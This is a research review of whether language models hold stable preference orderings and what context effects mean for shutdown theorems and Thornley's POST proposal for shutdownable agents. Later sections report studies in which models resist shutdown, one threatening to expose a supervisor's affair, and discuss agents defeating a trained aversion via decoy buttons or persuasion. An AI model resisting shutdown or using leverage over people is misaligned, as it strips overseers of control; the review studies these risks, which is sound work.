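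Cailloux and Destercke describe a stricter test by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer, who count two options as incomparable if someone will pay a small price to postpone choosing between them. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, because either option will do. The same test could work on a language model if postponing meant giving up something that reliably changed its choices elsewhere. If the model gave that up to postpone choosing between A and B, and still did so after a small improvement to A, that would be much better evidence of a gap than an even split is.

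## Testing whether reasoning, training or internal signals reveal an ordering

If a model's choices express an ordering with some error, reducing that error should make the choices agree with one another more often. Researchers have let models reason before answering, read preferences from the network's internal activity, and trained models to be consistent. Reasoning or training could also create an ordering, so more agreement doesn't show that one already existed.

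### Letting the model reason first

An experiment in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 285 prompts that pitted protecting a particular subject against the physical consequences of doing so. Each model answered every prompt four times, in separate conversations. All four of MiniMax M3's answers agreed on 25% of the prompts with thinking disabled and on 84% with adaptive thinking.

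Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that models satisfied completeness, transitivity and two axioms about gambles more often when they reasoned. The researchers tested completeness by asking each question in both orders and failing a model that changed its answer, so this test mainly measures order effects. In the tests on gambles, they told the models to maximise money, so reasoning may have helped just by improving the models' arithmetic.

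The table compares the MiniMax result with four earlier experiments: the value ladders of Ajayi and colleagues, the choices and prices for gambles, the Korean dilemmas, and the portfolios of Buchanan and Foster.

| Measure | Model | Little or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts where four answers agree | MiniMax M3 | 25% | 84% |
| Ladder curves that never fall | Average of six | 58% | 69% |
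| Choices that conflict with prices | Average of four | 48% | 31% |
| Dilemmas locked to one letter | Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 22% |
| Position bias in portfolio choices, log-odds | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Position bias in portfolio choices, log-odds | Qwen 3 8B | 0.31 | −1.14 |

In the portfolio choices, Qwen 3 8B's position bias changed direction and grew. Reasoning made Qwen about twice as sensitive to differences in value, which could make a bias look larger in log-odds. But the bias also grew relative to that sensitivity, from the equivalent of about 1.0 unit of portfolio value to 1.9.

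If reasoning only removes symmetric noise, it should strengthen whatever answer the model already leaned towards. A 60% preference might become 90%, but not 10%. MiniMax's average is consistent with this, since it put protection first in 44% of answers without thinking and 5% with it, but the results for individual prompts fit less well. The published percentages imply that without thinking, all four answers put protection first on 27 prompts, while with thinking this happened on none. If the model never leaned towards protection, chance would produce at most about 18 such prompts without thinking, so thinking probably reversed a preference on some prompts.

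Reasoning can also rationalize a choice without improving it. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered Qwen3-4B $31 today or a guaranteed $620 in a week. It chose the $31, as it had when the later sum was $85. In the $85 case it gave possible inflation as a reason, which couldn't justify either choice over a week. Yet on a standard questionnaire, the Qwen models had looked several times more patient than people.

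In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), between 70% and 97% of decisions to refuse or comply stayed the same when thinking was turned on, depending on the model and prompt set. We would expect this if the models had settled preferences that they already expressed accurately, but also if the written reasoning merely followed a decision the network had already made.

### Checking whether separate runs converge

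A better test would compare whole rankings from separate reasoning runs. A researcher could give every run the same 20 outcomes but vary their order, the wording and the first question. The sampling temperature would need to be high enough for the reasoning to differ between runs. Tak and colleagues always had the model output its most probable next token, so repeating a prompt would normally have produced the same reasoning.

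Each run could produce a transitive ranking even though the majority choices across runs form a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox. This would suggest that reasoning constructs a new ordering each time, or selects one of several existing orderings. A test that checked only for cycles within each run would miss the cycle across runs.

If the runs all produce the same ranking, the model may have had that ordering already, or every run may have constructed it in the same way. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to choose by expected money even without being told to. Choosing this way would give every run the same ranking of gambles. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher could have some runs compare pairs of outcomes, others score each outcome and others eliminate the worst. The outcomes should also be close in value, so that easy comparisons don't inflate the agreement.

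Reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the influence of the frame. When Tak and colleagues told a small Qwen model to pretend to be afraid, it reasoned about how a frightened person would choose and almost never gambled. This is weak evidence against an ordering, because the prompt asked for a performance. But a larger Qwen model was given no such instruction, and when choosing between $20 and $30, it considered whether the user expected it to answer "Indifferent" because an AI can't receive money, then took the $30. Consistent choices across runs could therefore reflect the same guess about what the user wants.

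### Reading preferences from activations

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the prompt. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers that researchers fit to predict something, such as how highly the model ranks a task. If a probe gave each option the same value in every frame and menu while the model's choices varied, that would be good evidence for noisy access to a stable ordering. If the value changed when two options swapped places, their order would be affecting the model's evaluation as well as its answer.

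*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* fitted a scale to each model's choices between pairs of tasks, then showed the model one task at a time and fitted a probe to predict the task's place on the scale. For new tasks, the predictions had a correlation with the scale of 0.87 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 for Qwen 3.5 122B. The correlations fell to 0.83 and 0.87 when the new tasks came from a topic left out of the fitting.

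Because the model saw only one task at a time, the probe's value couldn't depend on the alternative. This is some evidence that the models evaluate tasks independently of the menu. Every choice was between two tasks, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same values would predict choices from longer menus.

The researchers also used steering to test whether changing the signal changed the choice. They added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Gemma's rate of choosing a task rose from about 1% with the strongest push against it to 99% with the strongest push towards it. They tested both task orders, and a random direction of the same size had no effect. Steering didn't produce a similar swing in Qwen, even though the probe had predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's.

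By default, Gemma's probe gave harmful tasks lower values than benign ones, but it gave them higher values when the model played an evil character. In Qwen, the difference shrank but didn't reverse. The probe seems to measure how the current persona evaluates a task, but it did this poorly for some personas. For the evil character, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.24 with the fitted preferences.

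When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be sadistic, the default assistant's probe no longer predicted the model's preferences (correlation −0.10). They also found no clear sign of a single ordering underlying all the personas, though the default assistant could still have its own.

Steering can change a choice without showing how the model normally makes it. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between a model encoding information, using it to choose, and changing its choice when the information is altered. In one model, steering at layer 79 worked mostly by pushing the output towards a particular answer. When the researchers removed that part of the steering direction, the effect largely disappeared at layer 79 but remained at layer 65.

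The apparent effect of steering also depends on how it is measured. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), steering a model in a game about pain and pleasure strongly shifted the balance between the answers "2" and "3". Steering strength had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "2" among those two answers, but only 0.20 with the overall probability of "2".

A direct test for noisy access would take pairs where swapping the options reverses the choice and check whether the probe's ranking also reverses. If the ranking stayed the same, the position effect would probably arise after the model evaluates the options. If the ranking reversed, the probe would provide no evidence of a stable value behind the choices. Another probe might still find one, since several different probe directions predicted preferences in the persona study.

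### A clear signal with unstable choices

In their main experiment, published in June 2026, Rios-Sialer and colleagues showed that a model can have a clear internal signal and still choose inconsistently. They studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model that answers without reasoning. A probe at layer 26 distinguished short-term from long-term preferences with 99.2% accuracy. Using several methods, they traced the model's choices between sooner and later rewards to layers 17 to 35. Steering at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. Steering had a weaker effect at layer 26, where the probe worked best.

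They then gave this model and 29 others 960 investment prompts each. The choice was between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Most prompts also gave a time horizon, the date by which the results mattered. The table shows how often four of the models made the same choice in both orders.

| Time horizon | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
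|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 98% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 1 month | 29% | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months | 73% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 23% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 years | 65% | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 years | 83% | 6% | 100% | 94% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 98% | 73% |

With a horizon of one to five years, only the smaller payment arrives in time, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose almost entirely by the options' position. Its choices split about 50–50 overall, which could have been mistaken for indifference between the payments.

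A single ordering with a position bonus could explain part of this pattern. The model always took the smaller sum with a six-month horizon and the larger sum with a ten-year horizon, so the two might be close in value at horizons in between. If so, raising the larger payment from $100,000 to $500,000 should have made the model choose it more often, but it made almost no difference.

In at least 95% of prompts with a horizon of one to five years, the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini chose the payment that would arrive in time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models take the smaller sum whenever the horizon is under ten years, without considering which payment will arrive. In this experiment, that rule gives the same answers up to ten years as checking which payment will arrive in time. Changing the payment dates would distinguish the two methods.

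Some of these models became much less stable when the prompt stated no horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later payment 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% when it was listed first. Averaging the two log-odds leaves a lean of about 0.6 towards the later payment, alongside a bonus of about 2.2 for being listed second, although Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the result pure order bias. As with the portfolios, position mattered most where the prompt gave no clear reason to prefer one option.

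### Using axioms as a training signal

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes training models to satisfy the axioms of rational choice. The proposal relies on representation theorems, which prove that choices satisfy certain axioms if and only if some objective could explain them. Researchers can therefore measure inconsistency from a model's answers alone, without deciding what the model should value.

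Suppose a model has $10 to spend on apples and bread. When apples cost $1 and loaves $2, it buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. It could have bought 4 apples and 2 loaves for $8, so it seems to prefer the basket it bought. When the prices are reversed, it buys 4 apples and 2 loaves, although the first basket would now cost only $8. No single ranking explains both purchases if the model always prefers more of each good.

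We can measure the inconsistency by how far we must shrink the budgets before the contradiction disappears. Here we must shrink them to 80%, so the penalty is 0.2. Training would adjust the model to reduce this penalty across many such problems. Andrews would also present each problem in several wordings, so that a choice that changed with the wording could add to the penalty.

Even if the penalty were zero, the model could have a different ordering for each role, because Andrews tests consistency within one role at a time, such as a grocery shopper or an investor. The model could also have preferential gaps, because the task, like a forced choice, doesn't let it decline.

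Andrews's paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. As evidence that inconsistent models can be exploited, he cites Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper (2025), who built money pumps against language models. A money pump is a series of trades that the model's preferences lead it to accept but that leaves it worse off.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, later tested the equivalent for beliefs, a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that guarantees a profit. They asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for probabilities about stock returns. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the combined range. At prices matching those probabilities, someone who bought a bet paying $1 on each part and sold one on the whole would be certain to make about 3 cents.

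The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2% of the amount staked for GPT-OSS 120B, the most coherent model, and 20% for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. GPT-OSS gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so random variation wasn't the main cause of its incoherence. Its incoherence increased when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%, and almost disappeared when a single prompt asked for all 14 probabilities.

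The improvement might mean that GPT-OSS had a coherent forecast and expressed it better when it saw the questions together. But seeing them together also let it adjust its answers until they added up. The first explanation would be more plausible if the model's forecasts stayed the same when researchers grouped the questions differently.

### What training has changed

Training can reduce this kind of incoherence. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who trained models on the outcomes of real events and found that their forecasts became harder to exploit, even though the training didn't target consistency. But forecasts have correct answers, which can make a model's beliefs more consistent, and most preferences don't. Andrews cites no experiment that used his preference penalties to train a language model. The closest is Buchanan and Foster's fine-tuning, which gave Llama a fairly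 consistent attitude to risk at either of two target strengths, one 45 times the other. Consistency after training therefore doesn't show what the model preferred before.

The simpler goal of consistency training is to make a model respond the same way to different versions of a prompt. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes earlier methods that match the model's output probabilities or activations across versions, and adds methods that match its attention patterns and other internal states. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to make models give the same information when users rephrase a question.

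*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trains a model towards its majority answer across different wordings of a prompt. Agreement between answers improved on all 11 datasets, and training on some prompt formats also improved agreement on others. The paper concludes that this method can remove much of the inconsistency caused by wording.

If training makes a model choose consistently across wordings, its choices needn't reflect an earlier preference. Suppose a model chooses A over B in six of ten wordings, and training makes it choose A in all ten. The final choices don't show whether it started with a weak preference for A or with a preferential gap, in which case details of the wording happened to determine its original choices.

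Agreement across wordings doesn't guarantee an ordering. If a model's majority choices across wordings form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), training it to make the majority choice every time would produce the same cycle under every wording.

Another approach makes the answers to different questions fit together. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define the coherence of a set of answers as

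log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

Here a₁ is the answer to the first question, and each later term measures how predictable an answer is given the earlier ones. Their algorithm repeatedly picks a question and draws a new answer to it based on the current answers to all the others. They prove that under certain conditions the algorithm settles mostly on highly coherent sets of answers. They relate this to reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's idea of revising principles and judgements until they fit together.

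The algorithm produces coherence by design, so a coherent result doesn't show that the model already had an ordering. Comparing separate long runs would be more informative. If they kept ending with different rankings, that would mean several rankings fit the model's predictions about equally well. If they all ended with the same ranking, that would mean the original training had made it the most predictable, perhaps only because it is common in human writing.

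To test whether a model already has an ordering, researchers would have to predict the result of consistency training before running it. They could estimate an ordering from counterbalanced choices, then train one copy of the model to follow it on half the outcomes and another copy to follow the reverse on the same half. If both copies learned equally fast and generalized equally well to the other outcomes, the consistency training would probably be creating the ordering. If the reversed ordering took many more examples to learn and generalized less well, that would be evidence that ordinary training had already produced an ordering.

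## What context-dependent choices mean for the shutdown theorems

Three theorems in Thornley's 2024 paper suggest that useful agents will often interfere with their own shutdown. All three assume menu-independence, so they may not apply to a policy whose choices depend on the menu.

### The first theorem and its premises

The first theorem concerns an agent whose only options are to leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. The agent's action changes only the chance of a press, not what happens if the button is or isn't pressed. Given the premises below, an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that prefers to shut down will reliably try to cause it.

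Suppose the chance of shutdown is 10% if the agent tries to prevent it, 50% if it leaves the button alone and 90% if it tries to cause it. If the agent values continuing to run at 10 and shutting down at 4, these options have expected values of 9.4, 7 and 4.6, so an agent that maximises expected value would try to prevent shutdown. The theorem also covers agents that don't maximise expected value, as long as they meet six conditions.

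| Premise | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent ranks two options the same way on every menu |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it would choose at the next step, and judges its present actions accordingly |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent doesn't care whether it tried to influence the button, only about everything else that happens |
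| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between two prospects the agent values equally makes no difference to it |
| Transitivity | An agent that finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, finds X at least as good as Z |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y |

Thorstad calls the first premise Menu-Independence. Thornley also assumes that the agent never takes an action it ranks below another available one. A language model that samples its answers doesn't strictly meet this condition, even if it has a context-free ordering.

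The second theorem adds the assumption that preferences are complete, and suggests that useful agents will usually have a preference about whether the button is pressed. Suppose an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts within each length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. The third theorem shows that patient agents will accept losses to influence the button. In one example, an agent prefers discovering 101 facts later to discovering 50 now, so it gives up the 50 to prevent a shutdown.

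### Where the proof relies on menu-independence

The agent with the button chooses among three gambles on whether it keeps running or shuts down, never directly between those two outcomes. The proof derives a preference between the gambles from a preference between the outcomes, which requires the original preference to hold when the menu changes.

The proof also uses a gamble that isn't on the menu, which in the numerical example is leaving the button alone with only a 10% chance of a press. By Better Chances, the agent prefers this to leaving the button alone with a 50% chance of a press. It is indifferent between the imaginary gamble and preventing the press, because they differ only in whether it tried to influence the button. By transitivity, it prefers preventing the press to leaving the button alone with a 50% chance of a press. Menu-independence allows the proof to combine these comparisons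 even if they belong to different menus.

A compromise effect could break this chain. GPT-4 tended to favour the middle of three job candidates, and leaving the button alone is the middle option between preventing and causing a press. A policy with the same tendency might leave the button alone when all three options were available, but prevent a press when it couldn't cause one. The theorem wouldn't apply to this policy, but the policy would still resist shutdown in the second case.

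A policy can also violate menu-independence without affecting the result. The premise covers every option, so it is false if adding a third joke reverses the policy's ranking of the other two. But the proof needs menu-independence only for the button's outcomes and the gambles on them, so a restricted version of the theorem still applies if the policy ranks those consistently. Experiments on portfolios or job candidates are therefore weak evidence about shutdown. A better test would ask a model to choose between continuing to run and shutting down, then vary which of the three actions are available.

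### Why a failed premise doesn't make an agent safe

If an agent violates a premise of a theorem, the theorem no longer proves that the agent will interfere with the shutdown button, but the agent may still do so. Thornley argues that to be sure an agent will leave the button alone, we must be sure that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. He asks whether developers could train a useful agent to violate a given condition, and whether the violation would help keep the agent shutdownable. Context effects show that useful models can violate menu-independence, but not that violating it helps keep them shutdownable. If an agent favours preventing shutdown on every menu that offers the option, it will resist shutdown however erratic its other choices are.

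Designing an agent to have menu-dependent preferences does not guarantee that it will be safe. In 2015, Stuart Armstrong proposed adding a correction to an agent's utility function that always keeps the agent indifferent to the shutdown button. Thornley notes that such an agent violates Option Set Independence. But it behaves as if it were certain that it will never be shut down, so it has no incentive to preserve its ability to respond to the button.

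Changing the prompt can greatly change how often a model avoids shutdown. In a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad discusses, 13 models solved maths problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2%.

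The new instructions changed what the user had asked for, so these results don't demonstrate a framing effect. They do show that whoever writes the prompt can strongly influence whether a model resists. Information in a prompt can also encourage resistance. In another test that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. A model that is sensitive to wording might comply for a careful operator but resist after reading a hostile web page.

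### Preferences that depend on a request

Thorstad argues that the first theorem leaves out the most important case, in which people have already asked the agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, who prefers to eat something unpleasant found on a walk but prefers to drop it once told to. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running when nobody has objected and to shut down when someone has.

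A request to stop could change the agent's choice in two ways. It could be evidence that continuing to run would cause a disaster, so that even an agent with no special concern about the button would want to shut down. Or the agent could care about respecting requests, which violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Neither involves a context effect, because continuing to run after a request to stop and continuing to run when nobody asked are different outcomes, and a single context-free ordering can rank both. Safe behaviour therefore doesn't require unstable preferences.

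Thorstad concludes that the theorem alone doesn't show that it is hard to build an agent that would shut down to avert a catastrophe. Showing this would require further assumptions, such as that the agent cares little about what people want even when they state it emphatically.

Thornley doubts that training can guarantee a strong and general aversion to interfering with the shutdown button. An agent punished for blocking access to the button might learn to avoid only that, and later build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. The experiments on different writing tasks give this worry some support, because the importance Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave to preventing changes to an AI's values depended heavily on the task. An aversion measured in one setting may therefore be much weaker in another.

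### The gaps that safety proposals want

Thornley's proposal requires the agent's preferences to be incomplete in a way he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is one possible run of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. POST requires the agent to have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths, however much one of them is improved.

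The context effects in language models don't follow this pattern. Position and wording tend to matter most when options are close in value, whatever the options are, and they usually matter less as one option improves. A POST-agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however much one of them improves, and its preferences between trajectories of the same length should be firm even when the options are similar. A model that is unstable near ties may therefore have a preference about when it shuts down and lack the firm preferences that would make it useful.

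Thornley gives an example of an agent that wants paperclips and can either allow shutdown or resist it:

| Action | Chance of short run | Paperclips in short run | Chance of long run | Paperclips in long run | Average paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 10% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the average number of paperclips would resist shutdown. A POST-agent compares the actions separately for each run length, and allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at both lengths. Resisting would only make a long run more likely, which the agent doesn't value, so it allows shutdown. Thornley compares the agent to someone offered a free ice cream whose flavour depends on the spin of a wheel. Someone with no preference between the flavours wouldn't pay a dollar to bias the spin.

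The proof that POST-agents are safe also assumes a form of menu-independence. To extend the result from pairs to longer menus, Thornley assumes that an agent never chooses an option when it prefers another one on the menu. If adding a clumsier way of resisting shutdown acted as a decoy and made the original way more attractive, an agent that allowed shutdown when it had two options might resist when it had three. Context effects can therefore undermine this proof as well as the theorem that other agents are dangerous.

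Framing, order and menu effects could do the most damage when an agent chooses whether to resist shutdown. A POST-agent allows shutdown because resisting would leave it worse off, and Thornley acknowledges that the loss may be small. If so, the agent values the two actions almost equally, and an irrelevant feature could decide between them. His suggestion that people make the loss larger would help here too, because it would widen the gap between the options.

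A POST-agent's preferences would also be complete over the choices it faces in use. Thornley expects a competent agent always to give every possible trajectory length some probability, so it would choose only between prospects with the same possible lengths. With some further conditions, his argument implies that the agent ranks all such prospects. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also relies on incomplete preferences. It requires that blocking a requested shutdown always be worse than some other available action, and a ranking that shifts with the menu can't guarantee this.

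Thorstad objects that POST makes agents less useful. In one simple game, pressing a button extends the run and lets an agent collect more coins. A POST-agent randomises between the short and long runs, however many coins the longer run offers.

### Whether random choice shows a lack of preference

Thornley counts random choice as a lack of preference. A critic objected that Thompson sampling also produces random choices but doesn't involve incomplete preferences. A Thompson sampler designed only to maximize winnings can still vary its choices between two slot machines, because it draws a random guess about each machine's payout, based on what it has learned so far, and plays the one with the higher guess.

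Thornley replied that random choice does show a lack of preference in the relevant sense, because an agent with a preference would reliably choose what it preferred. He added that, whatever we call it, random choice between lengths makes it easier to train the behaviour that keeps an agent shutdownable.

His definition is consistent, but the objection weakens the next step in the argument, which is that an agent with no preference won't give anything up to change the odds. A Thompson sampler's choices vary because it is uncertain how to reach its goal, so it might well give something up to learn which machine is better. A language model with a single ordering and noisy answers would also count as having no preference under this definition. Researchers therefore need to test directly whether an agent gives something up to influence its shutdown.

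Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Their training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. In Thornley's account of the method, the agent can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate and has to choose at random. They measure neutrality as

−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

where P(l) is the probability of a trajectory of length l. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.47. The split has to occur within each fixed prompt. A model that always took the first option would also split evenly across shuffled prompts, but whoever ordered the options would control when it shut down.

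On new tasks, the fine-tuned language model achieved maximum usefulness and near-maximum neutrality. Cullen and colleagues then gave the models a different kind of task, in which they could pay to influence when shutdown happened:

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before training | After | Prompts where influencing was the likeliest choice, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
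| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 30% | 59% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 23% | 53% | 0% |

This is encouraging because the models hadn't been trained on such choices. If they always gave their most likely answer, they would almost never pay. But Thornley's proof requires an agent that never pays, and at the measured probabilities the models would pay about a quarter of the time.

### Whether exploitation would remove context effects

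Some researchers expect capable agents to lose their inconsistencies because inconsistency leads to losses. Agents with circular preferences, for example, are vulnerable to money pumps. Katja Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) discusses the argument that advanced agents will avoid such losses, and that "coherence theorems" show they must therefore maximise expected utility.

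Thornley replies that no such theorem exists. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy certain axioms, including completeness. It isn't about exploitation. Dutch book theorems are, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. Another candidate, the complete class theorem, assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

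Money-pump arguments link preferences to losses, but they need further assumptions. Someone who has mint ice cream with chocolate chips, and can't rank mint against pistachio with or without the chips, might swap it for pistachio and then swap the pistachio for plain mint, losing the chips for nothing. Thornley's solution is that she never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. This policy prevents the loss without requiring her to rank mint against pistachio.

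Under that policy, her choice between pistachio and plain mint depends on what she had before. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues that preferences that depend on the past in this way are irrational. Thornley answers that the policy need not be rational, as long as developers can train agents to follow it. His defence of incomplete preferences therefore relies on a useful kind of context-dependence.

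Position bias is easier to exploit. Suppose a model values two options equally but treats being listed first as worth $5. A trader who always lists the new option first could charge almost $5 per swap, so swapping one option for the other and back would cost the model almost $10. The model could protect itself only if it kept track of what it had paid.

Researchers have built money pumps against language models, but possible losses don't automatically make an agent coherent. According to AI Impacts, an agent will become coherent without outside intervention only if it detects the inconsistency, faces a large enough risk of loss to act, wants to become coherent because of that risk, and can change its own preferences. A chatbot that starts each conversation afresh may not even detect the inconsistency. Developers could make the change instead if the losses mattered to them.

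Removing context effects wouldn't necessarily make an agent safer. AI Impacts expects that as an agent becomes more coherent, it will keep similar goals but pursue them with less waste. A model that resists shutdown under some wordings and complies under others might, as it becomes more coherent, resist under all of them. Thornley's first theorem would then be more applicable.

### Whether agents would fill the gaps themselves

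*Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, argues that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them. In its example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. John likes pepperoni most, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy most, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

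John and David can do better by agreeing in advance that John won't veto the first swap and David won't veto the second. If one swap is more likely than the other, they can randomise the agreement so that they get pepperoni more often, mushroom less often, and anchovy as often as before. The agreement also gives the pair a complete ranking. If a single agent with preferential gaps works like this pair, it has a similar reason to fill the gaps, including those that were meant to keep it shutdownable.

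Thornley replied that the argument depends on the veto rule. He proposed that an agent instead reject a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by all the agent's standards and better by at least one. If John and David could foresee both swaps, they would go from mushroom to pepperoni under this rule without an agreement, so they would gain nothing by making one.

Wentworth objected that real agents rarely know which trades will come up. Thornley extended the rule to agents that assign probabilities to future trades. Another commenter suggested that the rule completes an agent's preferences over time, because each choice rules out others. Thornley accepted that this could happen after a wide enough range of choices, though it might take a very long time. He also acknowledged the unsolved problem that an agent following his rule may be indifferent to completing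 its preferences, in which case those preferences would not stop it from doing so.

This dispute doesn't show that context effects will disappear. John and David both influence every choice and plan for later ones, but in a language model with several orderings, each answer may depend on only one of them, and the orderings need not bargain. A training process that looks ahead could still favour more complete preferences, which is why *Why Not Subagents?* also considers a designer or gradient descent as the planner.

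### Why one reward doesn't guarantee one ordering

Thornley's theorem is about the agent that training produces, not the reward used to train it. A reward function can rank every outcome on a single scale and still produce a policy whose choices depend on the frame. Suppose outcome A earns a reward of 1.00, outcome B earns 0.99, and a policy always takes whichever comes first. Averaged over both orders, it earns 0.995, only 0.005 less than a policy that always takes A, so training does little to remove the position bias. If B earned nothing, the same bias would lower the average reward by 0.5. Even when a wrong choice loses a lot of reward, a policy may use the menu to estimate which option earns more, as the gambling agent trained on a single fixed reward did.

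The reward also doesn't determine what the policy will do in situations unlike those in training. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) that assumes an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. In some new situations, most of those functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption because models generalise from what they have learned, so one that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. The experiments across writing tasks partly support him, since the models' broad rankings barely changed between settings. But their rankings of similar outcomes changed more, so a weak preference for allowing shutdown might not carry over to a new situation.
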